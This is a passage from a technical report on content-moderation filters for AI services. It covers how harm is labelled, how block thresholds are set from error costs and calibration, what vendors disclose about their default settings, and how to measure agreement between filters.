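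These figures measure agreement within each team of three labellers, not disagreement between cultures. Tonneau and colleagues asked labellers to apply Twitter's written policy, whereas Jiang and colleagues asked people for their own opinions. Because each sample had its own team, a low kappa may reflect those three people rather than the language. The Turkish and Spanish teams could each agree perfectly among themselves and still differ from each other on what breaks the policy. To find out whether they do, a company would need bilingual labellers, or translations of the same texts for every team.

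The paper's first author reviewed every tweet that at least one labeller had marked as hateful, and corrected the label where it didn't fit the policy. This makes the labels more consistent across languages, but it carries any misreading by that reviewer into every language.

When a harm is rare, a bored labeller can mark everything neutral and almost always be right. Only about 0.3% of the tweets were hateful, so Tonneau and colleagues hid four known examples of policy-relevant content in each batch of 2,500 tweets and returned the whole batch to any labeller who missed one. Scams were also rare. Labellers agreed more than 97% of the time about whether a tweet was a scam, but the average kappa across languages was only 0.25, so a labelling report should give both numbers.

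### Separate labels for wording, intent and danger

Some disagreements about severity happen because one labeller is reacting to ugly language and another to the danger of the instructions. Separate labels avoid forcing these into one number. Zhang, Peng and Loftin (2026), in *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation*, use three yes/no criteria:

- Wording: does the text contain prominent offensive or sensitive language?
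- Intent: does the author support the harm, rather than report or criticise it?
- Danger: does the text itself give methods or details that someone could copy?

A question about how to kill someone and get away with it fails the intent criterion but passes the danger criterion, because it contains no instructions. Azure gives autopsy reports and advice on killing a stranger the same rating, but the danger criterion would also separate these. *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026), a benchmark for security threats, grades seven dimensions separately, each in three tiers.

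Zhang and colleagues had five people with backgrounds in language technology apply the criteria to 200 texts. On average, two labellers agreed on 70% of the texts for wording, 71% for intent and 83% for danger. These figures aren't corrected for chance, and the researchers deliberately included many hard cases. If half the texts had passed on wording and half had failed, 70% agreement would give a kappa of only 0.40. If few of the texts were dangerous, the higher agreement on danger may be partly due to chance.

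To label large datasets cheaply, the researchers had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 score each text from 0 to 10 on six factors, then turned the scores into labels with fixed rules. The rule for danger was:

dangerous = (harmful theme > 3) and (procedural steps > 4 or copyable detail > 4)

The majority vote of the five people matched the resulting labels for 82% of the texts on wording, 84% on intent and 98% on danger. A company could change the rule without scoring the texts again, which is much harder to do with a single severity level.

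A filter may confuse two criteria even when they are defined separately. Zhang and colleagues gave four language models one criterion at a time. For texts that should get different labels for intent and danger, the models got both labels right in only 6% to 53% of cases, depending on the model and dataset. Llama 3.1, for example, marked the question about killing someone as dangerous as well as malicious. The reference labels came from GPT-4.1's scores and the fixed rules, so some of the apparent errors may be mistakes in those labels, but there are probably too many for that to explain them all.

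### Labelling the action to take

Another option is to skip severity and label what the system should do. He and colleagues use four actions for requests that come with text or images. *Allow* means ordinary help, *warn* means help with a warning or restriction, *review* means the system must first establish a missing fact, and *refuse* means a rule forbids the help. If a user asks where the lift is and the photograph shows a fire, the system should warn the user and suggest a safe way out. If the user asks about a fire extinguisher with an illegible label, the right action is review, because the answer depends on the type of extinguisher.

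The extinguisher has no natural place on a severity scale. The harm could be grave or nonexistent, so a middle level would wrongly suggest moderate harm. With a label for missing information, the developer can also have the chatbot ask the user for it.

Two labellers chose the same action for 85.5% of 27,819 items (Cohen's kappa 0.755). The most common disagreement was between allow and warn, which accounted for 36% of disagreements. Most disagreements were about how to help or whether to check first. The labellers split between allow and refuse, the most consequential choice, on only 82 items, or 0.3% of all items.

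This kappa is well above BingoGuard's 0.53, but it doesn't prove that actions are easier to label than severity. The two studies differed in content, labellers and number of labels. The labellers who chose actions also had the complete set of rules for each item, which settled some questions that a severity rubric leaves to judgement. A fair test would have the same people label the same texts both ways.

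The main drawback of action labels is their dependence on the policy. If a company decides to allow something it used to refuse, it has to relabel every affected item. Severity labels stay valid when only the threshold moves. A company that expects its rules to change could label wording, intent and danger separately, add a label for missing information, and use written rules to derive the action from those labels.

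## Choosing the threshold

The right threshold depends on how bad it is for a particular customer when the filter blocks a harmless message or misses a harmful one, so no vendor can choose one that suits everyone. Vendors still have to pick defaults, and they publish little about why they picked them. A customer who can put rough numbers on how bad each error is can calculate a threshold, as long as the filter's scores are calibrated and the test messages resemble the real ones.

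### What vendors disclose about their defaults

| Service | Default | Published reason | As of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini API, Gemini 2.5 and later | adjustable filters off | the models' "inherent safety" | October 2026 |
| Azure OpenAI | Medium in all four harm categories | a "responsible experience" | June 2026 |
| Other models in Azure's catalogue | Medium for text models, Low for image models | none | June 2026 |
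| Amazon Bedrock Guardrails, API | none, the customer has to choose | not applicable | July 2026 |
| Amazon Bedrock Guardrails, web console | Medium, and High for prompt attacks, according to a third party | none | June 2026 |
| OpenAI moderation API | flags at undisclosed scores, blocks nothing | none | August 2026 |

Google's stated reason is that its models are safe enough for their default behaviour to cover most uses. It gives no test results alongside this claim, which may not hold for a customer who uses a model in an unusual way. In one of Google Cloud's code samples, a developer instructs the model to "Be as mean as possible", and the harassment filter blocks an answer that the user would have seen with the filter off.

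Microsoft's phrase about a responsible experience states a goal without explaining why Medium meets it better than Low. Microsoft's *Guardrails & controls for Models sold by Azure (classic)* lists Low, the strictest threshold, as the default for image models that customers call through a "serverless" API. The image generators in Azure OpenAI default to Medium instead, and Microsoft doesn't explain the difference.

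Amazon's API has no default filter strength because the field is required. The web console suggests Medium for the five harm categories and High for prompt attacks, according to *AWS > Bedrock > Guardrail > Settings*, a page by Turbot, which sells cloud management software.

Microsoft hasn't explained why it chose Medium as the default, though it may have compared all its settings on large amounts of data first. Customers who can't see the results don't know which errors Microsoft was willing to accept, so they can't tell whether the same trade-off suits a children's game or a crime archive.

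### Working out a threshold from costs

Suppose a message has probability p of being harmful. If the filter blocks it, the block is wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP, where C_FP is the cost of a wrong block. If the filter lets it through, the expected cost is p × C_FN, where C_FN is the cost of a miss. Blocking is cheaper when

(1 − p) × C_FP < p × C_FN

which rearranges to

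p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

Only the ratio of the two costs matters, so the table sets the cost of a wrong block to 1.

| Cost of a miss | Block when the probability of harm exceeds |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 0.09 |
| 50 | 0.02 |

A filter should allow a message with a 10% probability of harm if the possible harm is a mild insult (a miss is weighted 2), but not if it is a credible threat (a miss is weighted 50). One probability threshold therefore can't suit both mild and grave harms. Separate thresholds for each harm category help, but a category such as hate ranges from stereotypes to calls for murder. OpenAI's paired categories let a customer set a much lower threshold for hate/threatening than for hate.

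The customer has to decide how bad it is to miss a harmful message compared with wrongly blocking an acceptable one. Severity levels can't supply this ratio, because they rank harms without measuring how much worse one is than another. One way to find it is to ask how many acceptable messages the customer would block to stop one harmful one. A customer that wouldn't block 50 acceptable messages to stop one threat doesn't believe that missing the threat is 50 times as bad as wrongly blocking a message.

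The right threshold depends on the audience. Microsoft suggests a lower severity threshold for children's games than for adult ones, which implies that missing harmful content does more damage when the player is a child. The harm from wrongly blocking content varies too, since blocking someone's plea for help with thoughts of self-harm could do far more damage than blocking a joke.

### Why the rule needs calibrated scores

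The rule compares a probability with a ratio of losses, so it can go badly wrong if the filter's score isn't a real probability. For example, a filter might give 100 messages a score of 0.4 when only 10 of them are harmful. If a miss counts as a loss of 2 and a wrong block as a loss of 1, the threshold is 0.33 and the filter blocks all 100. The 90 wrong blocks add up to a loss of 90, whereas letting everything through would have meant a loss of 20.

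An error in calibration matters only if it moves a message across the threshold. If 64% of the messages a filter scores at 0.9 are harmful, blocking them is right at a threshold of 0.33 but wrong at 0.8. The earlier finding that no verdict changed when Hu rescaled the scores of six models also depends on the threshold. Each verdict went to the likelier label, which puts the threshold at 0.5, and this kind of rescaling doesn't move any score across 0.5. It can change verdicts at other thresholds. For example, halving the log-odds turns a score of 0.9 into 0.75, so a customer who blocks at 0.8 would start letting those messages through.

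Some filters don't produce scores that are useful for setting a threshold. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* reports on a guard model that writes out its reasoning before its verdict. Nearly all of its scores (99.8%) were zero or one, so moving the threshold from 0.3 to 0.7 would change almost none of its verdicts.

Even if a guard model gives its verdict as text, a customer can get a probability from it, and set a threshold on that, as long as the model exposes the values it assigns to its possible answer words. Ding and colleagues got a probability from Qwen3Guard this way, although *OpenGuardrails* (2025), which describes a platform with an adjustable threshold, argues that Qwen3Guard can't offer one because its verdict is text.

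If a filter returns only severity levels, the company using it can directly measure the probability p that a message at each level violates its policy. For example, if the policy forbids 40% of the messages that Azure rates as low severity, p is 0.4 for that level. The company should then block low-severity messages if missing a violation is twice as bad as wrongly blocking a message, but let them through if the two errors are equally bad.

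### One million messages

Suppose a service handles one million messages, of which 1% are harmful, and its filter has 90% recall and a 2% false positive rate. The filter blocks 9,000 of the 10,000 harmful messages. It also blocks 2% of the 990,000 harmless ones, or 19,800. Although both rates sound respectable, more than two thirds of the blocked messages are harmless.

The table compares this threshold with a higher one, where invented figures put recall at 70% and the false positive rate at 0.3%.

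| | No filter | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct blocks | 0 | 9,000 | 7,000 |
| Wrong blocks | 0 | 19,800 | 2,970 |
| Misses | 10,000 | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Total cost if a miss costs 2 | 20,000 | 21,800 | 8,970 |
| Total cost if a miss costs 50 | 500,000 | 69,800 | 152,970 |

The lower threshold is the best of the three options for grave harms, but it is worse than having no filter if a miss is only twice as bad as a wrong block.

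The share of harmful messages also affects which filter to buy. Hu writes the expected cost per message as

R = (1 − π) × FA + π × λ × Miss

where π is the share of messages that are harmful, FA is the false positive rate, Miss is the share of harmful messages that get through, and λ is the cost of a miss relative to a wrong block. In Hu's tests, Gemma-2-9B flagged more harmless items than gpt-4.1-mini but missed fewer harmful ones. If half the messages are harmful, Gemma is the cheaper of the two as soon as a miss costs 1.2 times as much as a wrong block. If 1% are harmful, a miss has to cost about 120 times as much.

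A low share of harmful messages can also spoil the scores' calibration. Suppose a vendor calibrated its filter on a test set that was half harmful, and among messages scoring 0.9, nine were harmful for every harmless one. On a service where harmless messages outnumber harmful ones by 99 to 1, a score of 0.9 would correspond to nine harmful messages for every 99 harmless ones, or about an 8% probability of harm. This assumes that each kind of message looks the same on the service as in the test set, which is optimistic. A customer should calibrate on a random sample of its own traffic, or at least correct for the difference in the share of harmful messages.

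### Best F1, a false positive budget or a review band

Many teams don't want to put a price on a missed threat, so they choose the threshold some other way. The most common choice in research is the threshold with the highest F1 score:

F1 = 2 × correct blocks / (2 × correct blocks + wrong blocks + misses)

F1 counts wrong blocks and misses equally, which assumes they are equally bad. The threshold with the best F1 also depends heavily on how much of the test set is harmful. On the million messages, the higher threshold has an F1 of 70% and the lower one 46%. On a test set that is half harmful, the higher threshold scores 82% and the lower one 94%. A team that tunes for F1 on a typical public benchmark and then deploys the filter on ordinary traffic will probably block too much.

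A false positive budget is easier to defend. The team decides what share of harmless messages it can afford to block, such as 0.3%, and takes the lowest threshold that stays within it. This needs only harmless messages for calibration, and most services have plenty. *ConformalGuard* (2026) applies a method called conformal calibration to language models that classify emails. In the usual form of the method, the developer scores n fresh harmless messages and computes, for each new message,

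p-value = (1 + number of those n that score at least as high) / (n + 1)

The filter acts on the message only if the p-value is within the budget. With a sample of n harmless messages, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), so a 1% budget needs at least 99 messages and a 0.1% budget at least 999. The guarantee holds on average, and only if future harmless messages resemble the sample.

With this method, Claude Sonnet 4's false positive rate fell from 4% to 0.8%, and its recall fell by 6.3 points. GPT-4o lost an unacceptable amount of recall when each email got a single score. Averaging three runs brought its recall back to 73% at a false positive rate of 0.5%, probably because the averages provided more distinct scores from which to choose a threshold. Amazon's InvokeGuardrailChecks API may have the same problem because it has only six possible scores.

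A budget for wrong blocks doesn't limit misses, so the team has to check recall separately. The guard model with nearly all its scores at zero or one kept only about a tenth of its recall at a 1% budget. *ConformalGuard* advises rejecting a classifier if the budget leaves too little recall, which seems right. For the most serious harms, it may make more sense to set the required recall first and accept the resulting number of wrong blocks.

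With a review band, the filter uses two thresholds and sends everything between them to a person. If a review costs C_R and the reviewer is always right, the rule is:

- allow when p < C_R / C_FN
- block when p > 1 − C_R / C_FP
- review everything in between.

Suppose we assign a loss of 1 to a wrong block and 0.2 to a review. If a miss has a loss of 2, people should review messages whose probability of being harmful is between 0.1 and 0.8. If a miss has a loss of 50, the review range widens to 0.004–0.8. For grave harms, reviewing this wider range is often better than blocking every message above 0.02, because 49 out of 50 messages at that threshold are harmless.

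*Cost-Aware Abstention for LLM-Based IT Ticket Classification* (2026) uses the same reasoning to decide when software should route a support ticket without a human check. A wrong route costs 5 and a human check costs 1, so automatic routing has the lower expected cost when the route is more than 80% likely to be correct. For an older kind of classifier, the researchers tried five thresholds on labelled tickets. A threshold of 0.6 gave the lowest cost per ticket, and 0.8 gave a cost 16% higher. If the costs were the same in both cases, that classifier's scores were probably too low, and using the formula without checking the scores would have wasted reviewers' time.

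At 30 seconds each, moderators would need 240 hours to review the 28,800 messages flagged at the lower threshold. Review also doesn't suit a live chatbot, because the user won't wait for a moderator.

### FlexGuard's adjustable strictness

Ding and colleagues built FlexGuard for operators whose policies differ or change. Its score from 0 to 100 is meant to express severity, so an operator can become stricter by lowering the threshold. The researchers propose thresholds of 20, 40 and 60 for their strict, moderate and loose policies, and 40 for anyone without a stated policy. An operator with some labelled examples can instead try every threshold from 0 to 100 and keep the one with the highest F1.

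FlexGuard was trained on public datasets that have only safe/unsafe labels, so a language model first scored each text against a rubric. FlexGuard then rescaled the scores of texts labelled safe to between 0 and 40, and those of texts labelled unsafe to between 40 and 100. A text that the language model scored at 10, in the benign tier, becomes a 46 if it was labelled unsafe, which is in the moderate tier. FlexGuard's severity scores therefore partly reflect the policies behind those older datasets.

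The test set has 2,000 prompts and 2,000 responses, all in English. Half are benign, and the rest are spread evenly over the four harmful tiers. The table gives each model's average F1 score over the three policies and its score on the policy where it did worst. Every model except GPT-5 had a separate threshold for each policy. GPT-5 had the policy in its prompt.

| Model | Prompts, average | Prompts, worst | Responses, average | Responses, worst |
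|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlexGuard, fitted thresholds | 81.8 | 78.3 | 80.3 | 75.8 |
| FlexGuard, thresholds of 20, 40 and 60 | 80.3 | 76.6 | 78.7 | 75.8 |
| Qwen3Guard | 75.1 | 67.1 | 76.6 | 69.2 |
| BingoGuard | 74.2 | 68.3 | 76.6 | 74.8 |
| WildGuard | 70.8 | 59.2 | 65.3 | 54.6 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 59.1 | 54.0 | 68.9 | 66.7 |
| GPT-5 | 73.3 | 71.0 | 77.4 | 74.1 |

FlexGuard scores highest in every column, but the fitting procedure made some of the other filters look worse than they are. A filter that flags everything in this test set scores 66.67 under the strict policy, where half the items are forbidden, and 54.55 under the moderate one. Llama Guard 3 scores exactly 66.67 under the strict policy for both prompts and responses, and WildGuard scores 54.55 for responses under the moderate policy. The thresholds chosen as best in these cases apparently flagged every item. With its ordinary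 safe/unsafe verdicts, WildGuard scored 77.54 on the same responses.

Qwen3Guard also does better on responses without a fitted threshold. It averages 77.8 in loose mode, which cuts FlexGuard's lead to 2.5 points. On prompts, FlexGuard still leads the best rival guard by about 6 points.

FlexGuard also had an advantage because it was trained on a rubric like the one used to label the test data. On public benchmarks labeled by other people, it averaged 84.0 for prompts, level with Qwen3Guard's loose mode and just behind BingoGuard. For responses, it scored less than a point higher than Qwen3Guard.

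The most useful finding may be how much training on severity scores helps. The same base model averaged 64.3 on prompts when trained only on safe/unsafe labels, and 64.6 when trained to output a continuous score based on those labels. When trained on scores from the rubric, rescaled to fit the labels, it averaged 77.9, and further training raised that to 81.8. An operator who wants adjustable strictness should therefore ask whether a guard model was trained on severity labels, since a finely graded score doesn't show that it was.

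### Thresholds that spread without fresh testing

Developers often inherit a threshold from the software they build on. Mozilla.ai's wrapper around OpenAI's moderation API, for example, rejects a message if OpenAI flags it or if its highest category score exceeds 0.5, according to *OpenAI Moderation Guardrail Usage*, an undated guide. The guide doesn't explain why the threshold is 0.5. Under the cost rule, that number would mean that a miss is as harmful as a wrong block, whether the content is harassment or sexual content involving minors. Developers can change the threshold, but even if they raise it, the wrapper will still reject anything OpenAI flags.

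Researchers also use 0.5, which *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a test of guard models on Southeast Asian languages and cultures, describes as common practice. In its tests, the F1 scores of ShieldGemma and Llama Guard 3 peaked at a threshold of around 0.1. A developer who left these models at 0.5 would miss harms that they can detect, though 0.1 may not be the right threshold for a given developer.

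A default can also turn into a recommendation as other companies copy it. One Turbot page describes Medium as Amazon's console default, while Turbot's *Hate Filter Output Strength* calls it the "AWS-recommended baseline". But *Build safe generative AI applications like a Pro*, a March 2026 AWS blog post reposted by HKU SPACE, a college in Hong Kong, tells customers to start at High and test on representative traffic. If there are too many false positives, they should move down to Medium and then, if necessary, to Low.

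A customer who follows these steps may fail a security audit. *Configure Content Filter Strength for Bedrock Guardrails*, a July 2026 compliance rule from the security company Trend Micro, requires at least Medium in all five harm categories and rates anything lower as a high risk. Trend Micro argues that weak settings let more harmful content through and that an intruder could lower them on purpose. Both points are fair, but the rule gives no figures on how much more gets through at Low. It also sets no limit on over-blocking, so a guardrail at High in every category passes however many legitimate messages it blocks. A company that chose Low after careful testing would fail, so it should keep its test results to justify an exception.

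### When the filter changes and the threshold doesn't

A well-chosen threshold can become outdated when the moderation model changes, so OpenAI warns that score-based rules may need recalibration. For example, a company that blocks harassment at 0.4 could block twice as much, or half as much, after an upgrade. The guide to Mozilla.ai's wrapper suggests pinning a dated version of the model, which keeps the scores comparable until the company is ready to retest.

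Google Cloud's customers should retest when they move to a new Gemini model, since the filter may change with it. Amazon has introduced a second tier of filters, which AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces tiers for content filters and denied topics* (2025) describes as better at handling typing errors and as covering up to 60 languages. Customers who opt in keep the settings Low, Medium and High, but a different classifier determines which content reaches each setting, so the labels change meaning in practice.

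Ratings can also change without notice. In *Content Filter Severity Downgrade* (2026), a thread on Microsoft's support forum, a customer reported in January that Azure had begun to rate certain prompts as low-severity violence after blocking them as high, though the customer hadn't changed any settings. The prompts were Korean requests for technology news and for news about Yemen, so the new rating was probably an improvement. Microsoft's reply dealt with the customer's filter settings and didn't explain the change. This is one customer's account, and something other than a change by Microsoft could be the cause.

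The simplest protection is to run a fixed set of messages through the filter regularly and compare the levels or scores with the previous run. Nobody has to label anything new, because only the messages whose results changed need reading. *ConformalGuard* recommends rescoring and recalibrating after any change to the model or its prompt.

The set has to be large enough to reveal the errors that matter. Microsoft suggests that customers start with 50 texts or images per category. If a filter blocks none of 50 harmless texts, its true false positive rate could still be as high as 6%. When there are no errors, a rough upper limit on the rate, at 95% confidence, is 3 divided by the number of texts. On the service with a million messages, a 6% rate would mean more than 59,000 wrong blocks. Ruling out a rate above 1% takes about 300 harmless texts with no errors.

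Live traffic can fill the gap. AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* describes a detect mode that records what a guardrail would have caught without blocking anything, so a customer can try a new strength on real users before enforcing it. Detect mode also helps when the traffic changes. If a news event raises the share of harmful messages from 1% to 5%, scores calibrated on last month's messages will be too low, even though the filter hasn't changed.

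## Measuring how far filters agree

Two filters can agree on 95% of messages and still flag mostly different ones, so a single agreement figure is a poor guide to whether one filter could replace the other. A useful comparison also covers why they disagree, which is mainly because of differences in harm categories, definitions of severity and thresholds, or errors by one of the models. Researchers have reported agreement ranging from almost none to fairly high, but they measured it in such different ways that their figures can't be ranked.

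### Setting up the comparison

Both filters need to rate the same items with the same context. If one receives only a user's message and the other also receives the chatbot's answer, they are doing different tasks. A random sample of the company's own traffic shows how often the two would disagree in practice. That sample will contain few harmful messages, though, so it helps to add a second sample with many more of them and to report results for the two samples separately.

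Next, the tester should match the filters' harm categories and calculate agreement with and without any category that only one filter has. In the therapy study, for example, most of the gap between Llama Guard 3 and the other two filters came from the specialized advice category.

The tester should then record each filter's version, the test date, the thresholds and the scale used, such as Azure's four-level or eight-level scale. *Lost in Moderation* (2025), a test of five commercial APIs, lists a version for each. If the filter is a general-purpose model, the tester should also record the prompt, because Civelli and colleagues changed how readily models flagged content by giving them a political character to play.

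Some models refuse to judge the worst content. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) tested general-purpose models as moderators on posts from the social network Bluesky. Google's Gemini 3.5 refused 11.4% of the posts in one part of the test. Leaving refusals out can make agreement look better than it would be in use, so testers should count them separately.

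It also helps to check how consistently each filter rates the same content. Fasching and Lelkes (2025), in *Model-Dependent Moderation*, gave four general-purpose models ten differently worded prompts for the same 1,000 sentences. Each model was very consistent across the prompts, with a Krippendorff's alpha above 0.9, so the disagreement between models was probably not caused by the prompt wording.

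Finally, the tester should compare yes/no decisions and rankings separately, using a different statistic for each, because decisions depend on thresholds and rankings don't. *LALM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a benchmark for models that judge spoken conversations, uses Cohen's kappa for safe/unsafe labels and a weighted kappa for severity from 0 to 5. It also uses Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two judges put everything in the same order and about 0 if their orders are unrelated.

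### Two ways to get a low kappa

Suppose two filters each flag 5% of 1,000 items, and half of their flags are the same. Both flag 25 items, each flags another 25 alone, and both pass the remaining 925. They agree on 950 items, or 95%. Two filters that each flagged a random 5% would agree on 0.05² + 0.95² = 90.5%, so

κ = (0.95 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) = 0.47

Now suppose two filters rank the 1,000 items identically, but one flags the top 2% and the other the top 10%. Both flag 20 items, the stricter filter flags another 80, and both pass 900. They agree on 92% of items. Chance agreement is 0.02 × 0.10 + 0.98 × 0.90 = 88.4%, so

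κ = (0.92 − 0.884) / (1 − 0.884) = 0.31

Filters with identical rankings can thus have a lower kappa than filters that share only half their flags, just because their thresholds differ. Two filters with flag rates of 2% and 10% can have a kappa of at most 0.31, which they reach when the stricter one flags everything the looser one does. A tester can calculate this ceiling from the flag rates alone.

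To find out whether thresholds cause the disagreement, the tester can adjust them until both filters flag the same number of items, then calculate kappa again. If the filters rank the items identically, kappa will rise from 0.31 to 1. The filters that each flag 5% already flag the same number, so their disagreement must come from how they rank the items. The test works best with fine-grained scores, because a filter that returns only four levels may have no threshold that produces the right number of flags.

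One way to compare two filters' rankings directly is to take every pair of items and count how often both filters put the pair in the same order. Pairs that either filter rates equally have to be ignored, since a filter such as Azure's will put most everyday messages on the bottom level. The result is 100% for identical rankings and about 50% for unrelated ones.

The rank correlation between OpenAI's and Azure's filters could be low even if both worked perfectly, because OpenAI's API ranks items by probability and Azure's ranks them by severity.

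### Gwet's AC1

Kappa can be very low when nearly all items belong to one class, as it was for the people who labelled rare scams in tweets. AC1, a statistic named after the statistician Kilem Gwet, is less sensitive to rare classes. It has the same formula as kappa but estimates chance agreement differently. For yes/no verdicts,

chance agreement = 2f(1 − f)

where f is the average of the two filters' flag rates. If both filters flag 5%, chance agreement is 9.5% instead of 90.5%. The table applies both statistics to the two examples above and to a third pair of filters, which each flag 5% but never flag the same item.

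| | Half of flags shared | Same ranking, different thresholds | No flags shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both flag | 25 | 20 | 0 |
| Only one flags | 50 | 80 | 100 |
| Both pass | 925 | 900 | 900 |
| Raw agreement | 95% | 92% | 90% |
| Kappa | 0.47 | 0.31 | −0.05 |
| AC1 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.89 |

In the last column, two filters that never flag the same item still have an AC1 of 0.89, because they both pass the same 900 items. AC1's weakness is that when harm is rare, it mostly measures agreement about harmless content. A report should give AC1 alongside kappa, the number of items both filters flag, and the number only one flags.

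### Finding the cause

A tester can check the four causes in turn, so that each step removes one explanation.

| Possible cause | Test |
|---|---|
| Harm categories | Drop the categories that only one filter has, and recalculate. |
| Threshold | Make both filters flag the same number of items, and recalculate. |
| Severity definition | Look up the remaining disagreements in both vendors' definitions. |
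| Model error | Have people judge the rest against a written policy. |

None of the studies below goes through all four steps, so most of their results fit more than one cause.

### Filters that look for different things

Gugg, Niederländer and colleagues (2026) found the lowest agreement, in *Navigating the Sea of LLM Evaluation*. They ran responses from five chatbots through four classifiers, each from a different safety benchmark. One detects refusals, another detects compliance with harmful requests, and a third detects hate speech. The fourth, Perspective API, scores toxic language. Comparing every pair of classifiers on four sets of prompts gave 24 kappas. Of these, 22 were below 0.20, and the highest was 0.38.

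The classifiers mostly measured different things. A polite, complete guide to making a bomb complies with a harmful request, but its language isn't toxic. The kappas fit this explanation. The two classifiers for refusal and compliance had kappas of 0.07 to 0.38 with each other, and the two for toxic and hateful language had kappas of 0.08 to 0.33. Every other pair scored 0.06 or lower. Gugg and colleagues suggest that shared training data or similar architectures produced the higher kappas, which could also be true.

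In *RAG-Safety-Bench*, Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) compared filters with more similar jobs. Their benchmark tests chatbots that look up documents before answering. They put 346 harmful questions to five open models, with and without various kinds of documents, and had three guard models judge the responses. Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard had a kappa of 0.66. ShieldGemma's kappas with the other two were 0.47 and 0.48.

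The overall flag rates were fairly close, but the rates for particular kinds of request were not.

| Kind of request | Llama Guard 3 | ShieldGemma | WildGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud and scams | 14.8% | 0.2% | 16.2% |
| Financial crimes | 17.2% | 0.8% | 23.0% |
| Cyberattacks | 24.0% | 4.2% | 22.2% |
| Chemical weapons | 15.8% | 33.0% | 19.0% |
| Murder | 11.0% | 25.5% | 20.5% |
| All requests | 14.1% | 16.9% | 19.6% |

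ShieldGemma checks for dangerous content, harassment, hate speech and sexually explicit content. Fraud doesn't clearly belong to any of these categories, which probably explains the gap on fraud. The gap on chemical weapons is harder to explain, because all three filters should cover them, yet ShieldGemma flagged twice as many responses as Llama Guard. ShieldGemma could have a lower threshold for this kind of content, a broader definition of danger, or more false alarms, but we can't tell which from flag rates alone.

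A difference in overall strictness can't be the main reason for ShieldGemma's low kappas. If ShieldGemma ranked the responses exactly as the other two filters did, the overall flag rates in the table would give kappas of about 0.9.

Llama Guard 3 was one of the two models that agreed most in that study, but it was the outlier in another. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues ran three guard models on 308,308 sentences from web pages in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026). MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard had a kappa of 0.60, but Llama Guard had only 0.34 with MD-Judge and 0.30 with Qwen3Guard.

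Llama Guard's categories are a likely reason for its disagreement with other filters. Among sentences that four simpler filters had all passed, more than two thirds of Llama Guard's flags were for intellectual property or privacy. *RAG-Safety-Bench* leaves out both categories, as well as specialized advice, which may be why Llama Guard agreed better with other filters there. However, the two studies also compared it with different models on different text.

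### Scores that measure different things

Fasching and Lelkes tested how seven systems rate identical hate speech. They generated more than 1.3 million sentences by combining the names of 125 groups of people with set phrases, most of them hostile. Every group appears in the same 7,668 hateful sentences, so differences in how a system rates sentences about different groups can't come from the rest of the wording. The systems were the moderation APIs of OpenAI and Mistral, Perspective API, and four general-purpose models: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Mistral Large and DeepSeek V3.

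Average scores for hateful sentences ranged from 0.51 for Perspective API to 0.94 for Mistral's moderation API. Part of this gap exists because some scores measure severity and others measure confidence. The researchers asked the general-purpose models to rate hate speech from 1 to 10, where 5 meant moderate and 10 meant extreme. OpenAI's and Mistral's moderation APIs returned their confidence that the text was hateful, so GPT-4o's average severity score of 0.57 doesn't necessarily conflict with Mistral's average confidence of 0.94.

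Comparing the OpenAI and Mistral APIs with each other is fairer, since both return confidence scores. For hateful sentences about "woke people", OpenAI's average score was 0.42 and Mistral's was 0.94. Fasching and Lelkes also inferred the score at which each API starts to flag hate speech, about 0.40 for OpenAI and 0.63 for Mistral. Mistral's higher threshold didn't make it more lenient, because its scores were so much higher. A customer can't tell which of two filters is stricter by comparing their thresholds.

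Different thresholds can't explain all of the disagreement, because the two APIs ranked some sentences in opposite orders. Mistral's API gave positive sentences about Ku Klux Klan members a score above 0.99, higher than its average for hateful sentences about woke people. OpenAI's gave the positive sentences 0.03 and the hateful ones 0.42. Whatever thresholds were set, the APIs could agree on both kinds of sentence only if they flagged both or neither. Mistral's high score for the positive sentences may not be an error, since some sites would want to block praise for the Klan. Mistral has since retired the model behind these results, so they may not apply to its current filter.

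Flag counts can also rule out thresholds as the only cause of disagreement, even without scores. *Inconsistencies in Classification of Online News Articles* (2026) compares three companies that tell advertisers which news articles are safe to advertise beside. IAS rated the largest share of articles unsafe and Oracle the smallest, but IAS passed 21 articles that Oracle considered unsafe. If the two differed only in their thresholds, IAS would have flagged everything Oracle flagged.

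### One policy, read in different ways

Majumdar and colleagues removed much of the category problem by giving all the general-purpose models the same labels. For each post, the models chose one of nine harms, "other unsafe" or no moderation. The test used about 1,000 posts that Bluesky had already moderated. With short definitions of the labels and examples of earlier moderation decisions, Google's open model Gemma 4 and its commercial model Gemini 3.5 reached an AC1 of 0.82. With the full written policy instead of examples, Gemma 4 and Alibaba's Qwen3.5 reached 0.78.

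With that many labels, an AC1 of 0.82 means the two models chose the same label for 82% to 84% of the posts. Kappa would probably be almost as high, because the researchers balanced the sample across the nine harms and no single label dominated. AC1 was higher on a random sample of posts, but people judged only 2.7% of those to be unsafe, so most of that agreement was about harmless content.

When Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 disagreed, they often relied on different parts of the policy. For example, one post said that punching Nazis should be as American as baseball. Gemma labelled it a threat and cited the ban on promoting violence. Qwen labelled it safe and cited the exception for provocative political opinions.

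Two of the researchers reviewed these disagreements and chose the better label in each case. For posts that Gemma labelled "sexual" and Qwen labelled "porn", they preferred Gemma's label in 89% of cases, which suggests that Qwen was often wrong. When the models were split between "rude" and "safe", the reviewers agreed on the better label in only 40% of cases, so it's hard to say that either model made an error. Across all the disagreements, the kappa between the two reviewers was 0.27.

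Giving filters the same policy helps only if they follow it. With Bluesky's full policy in its prompt, Llama Guard 4 flagged 55% of the moderated posts, while Llama 4, the general-purpose model Meta developed it from, flagged 92%. People considered 84% of the posts unsafe. Majumdar and colleagues conclude that training a guard model on fixed categories makes it hard to steer with a prompt.

### Why the figures can't be ranked

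| Study | Items | Measure | Result |
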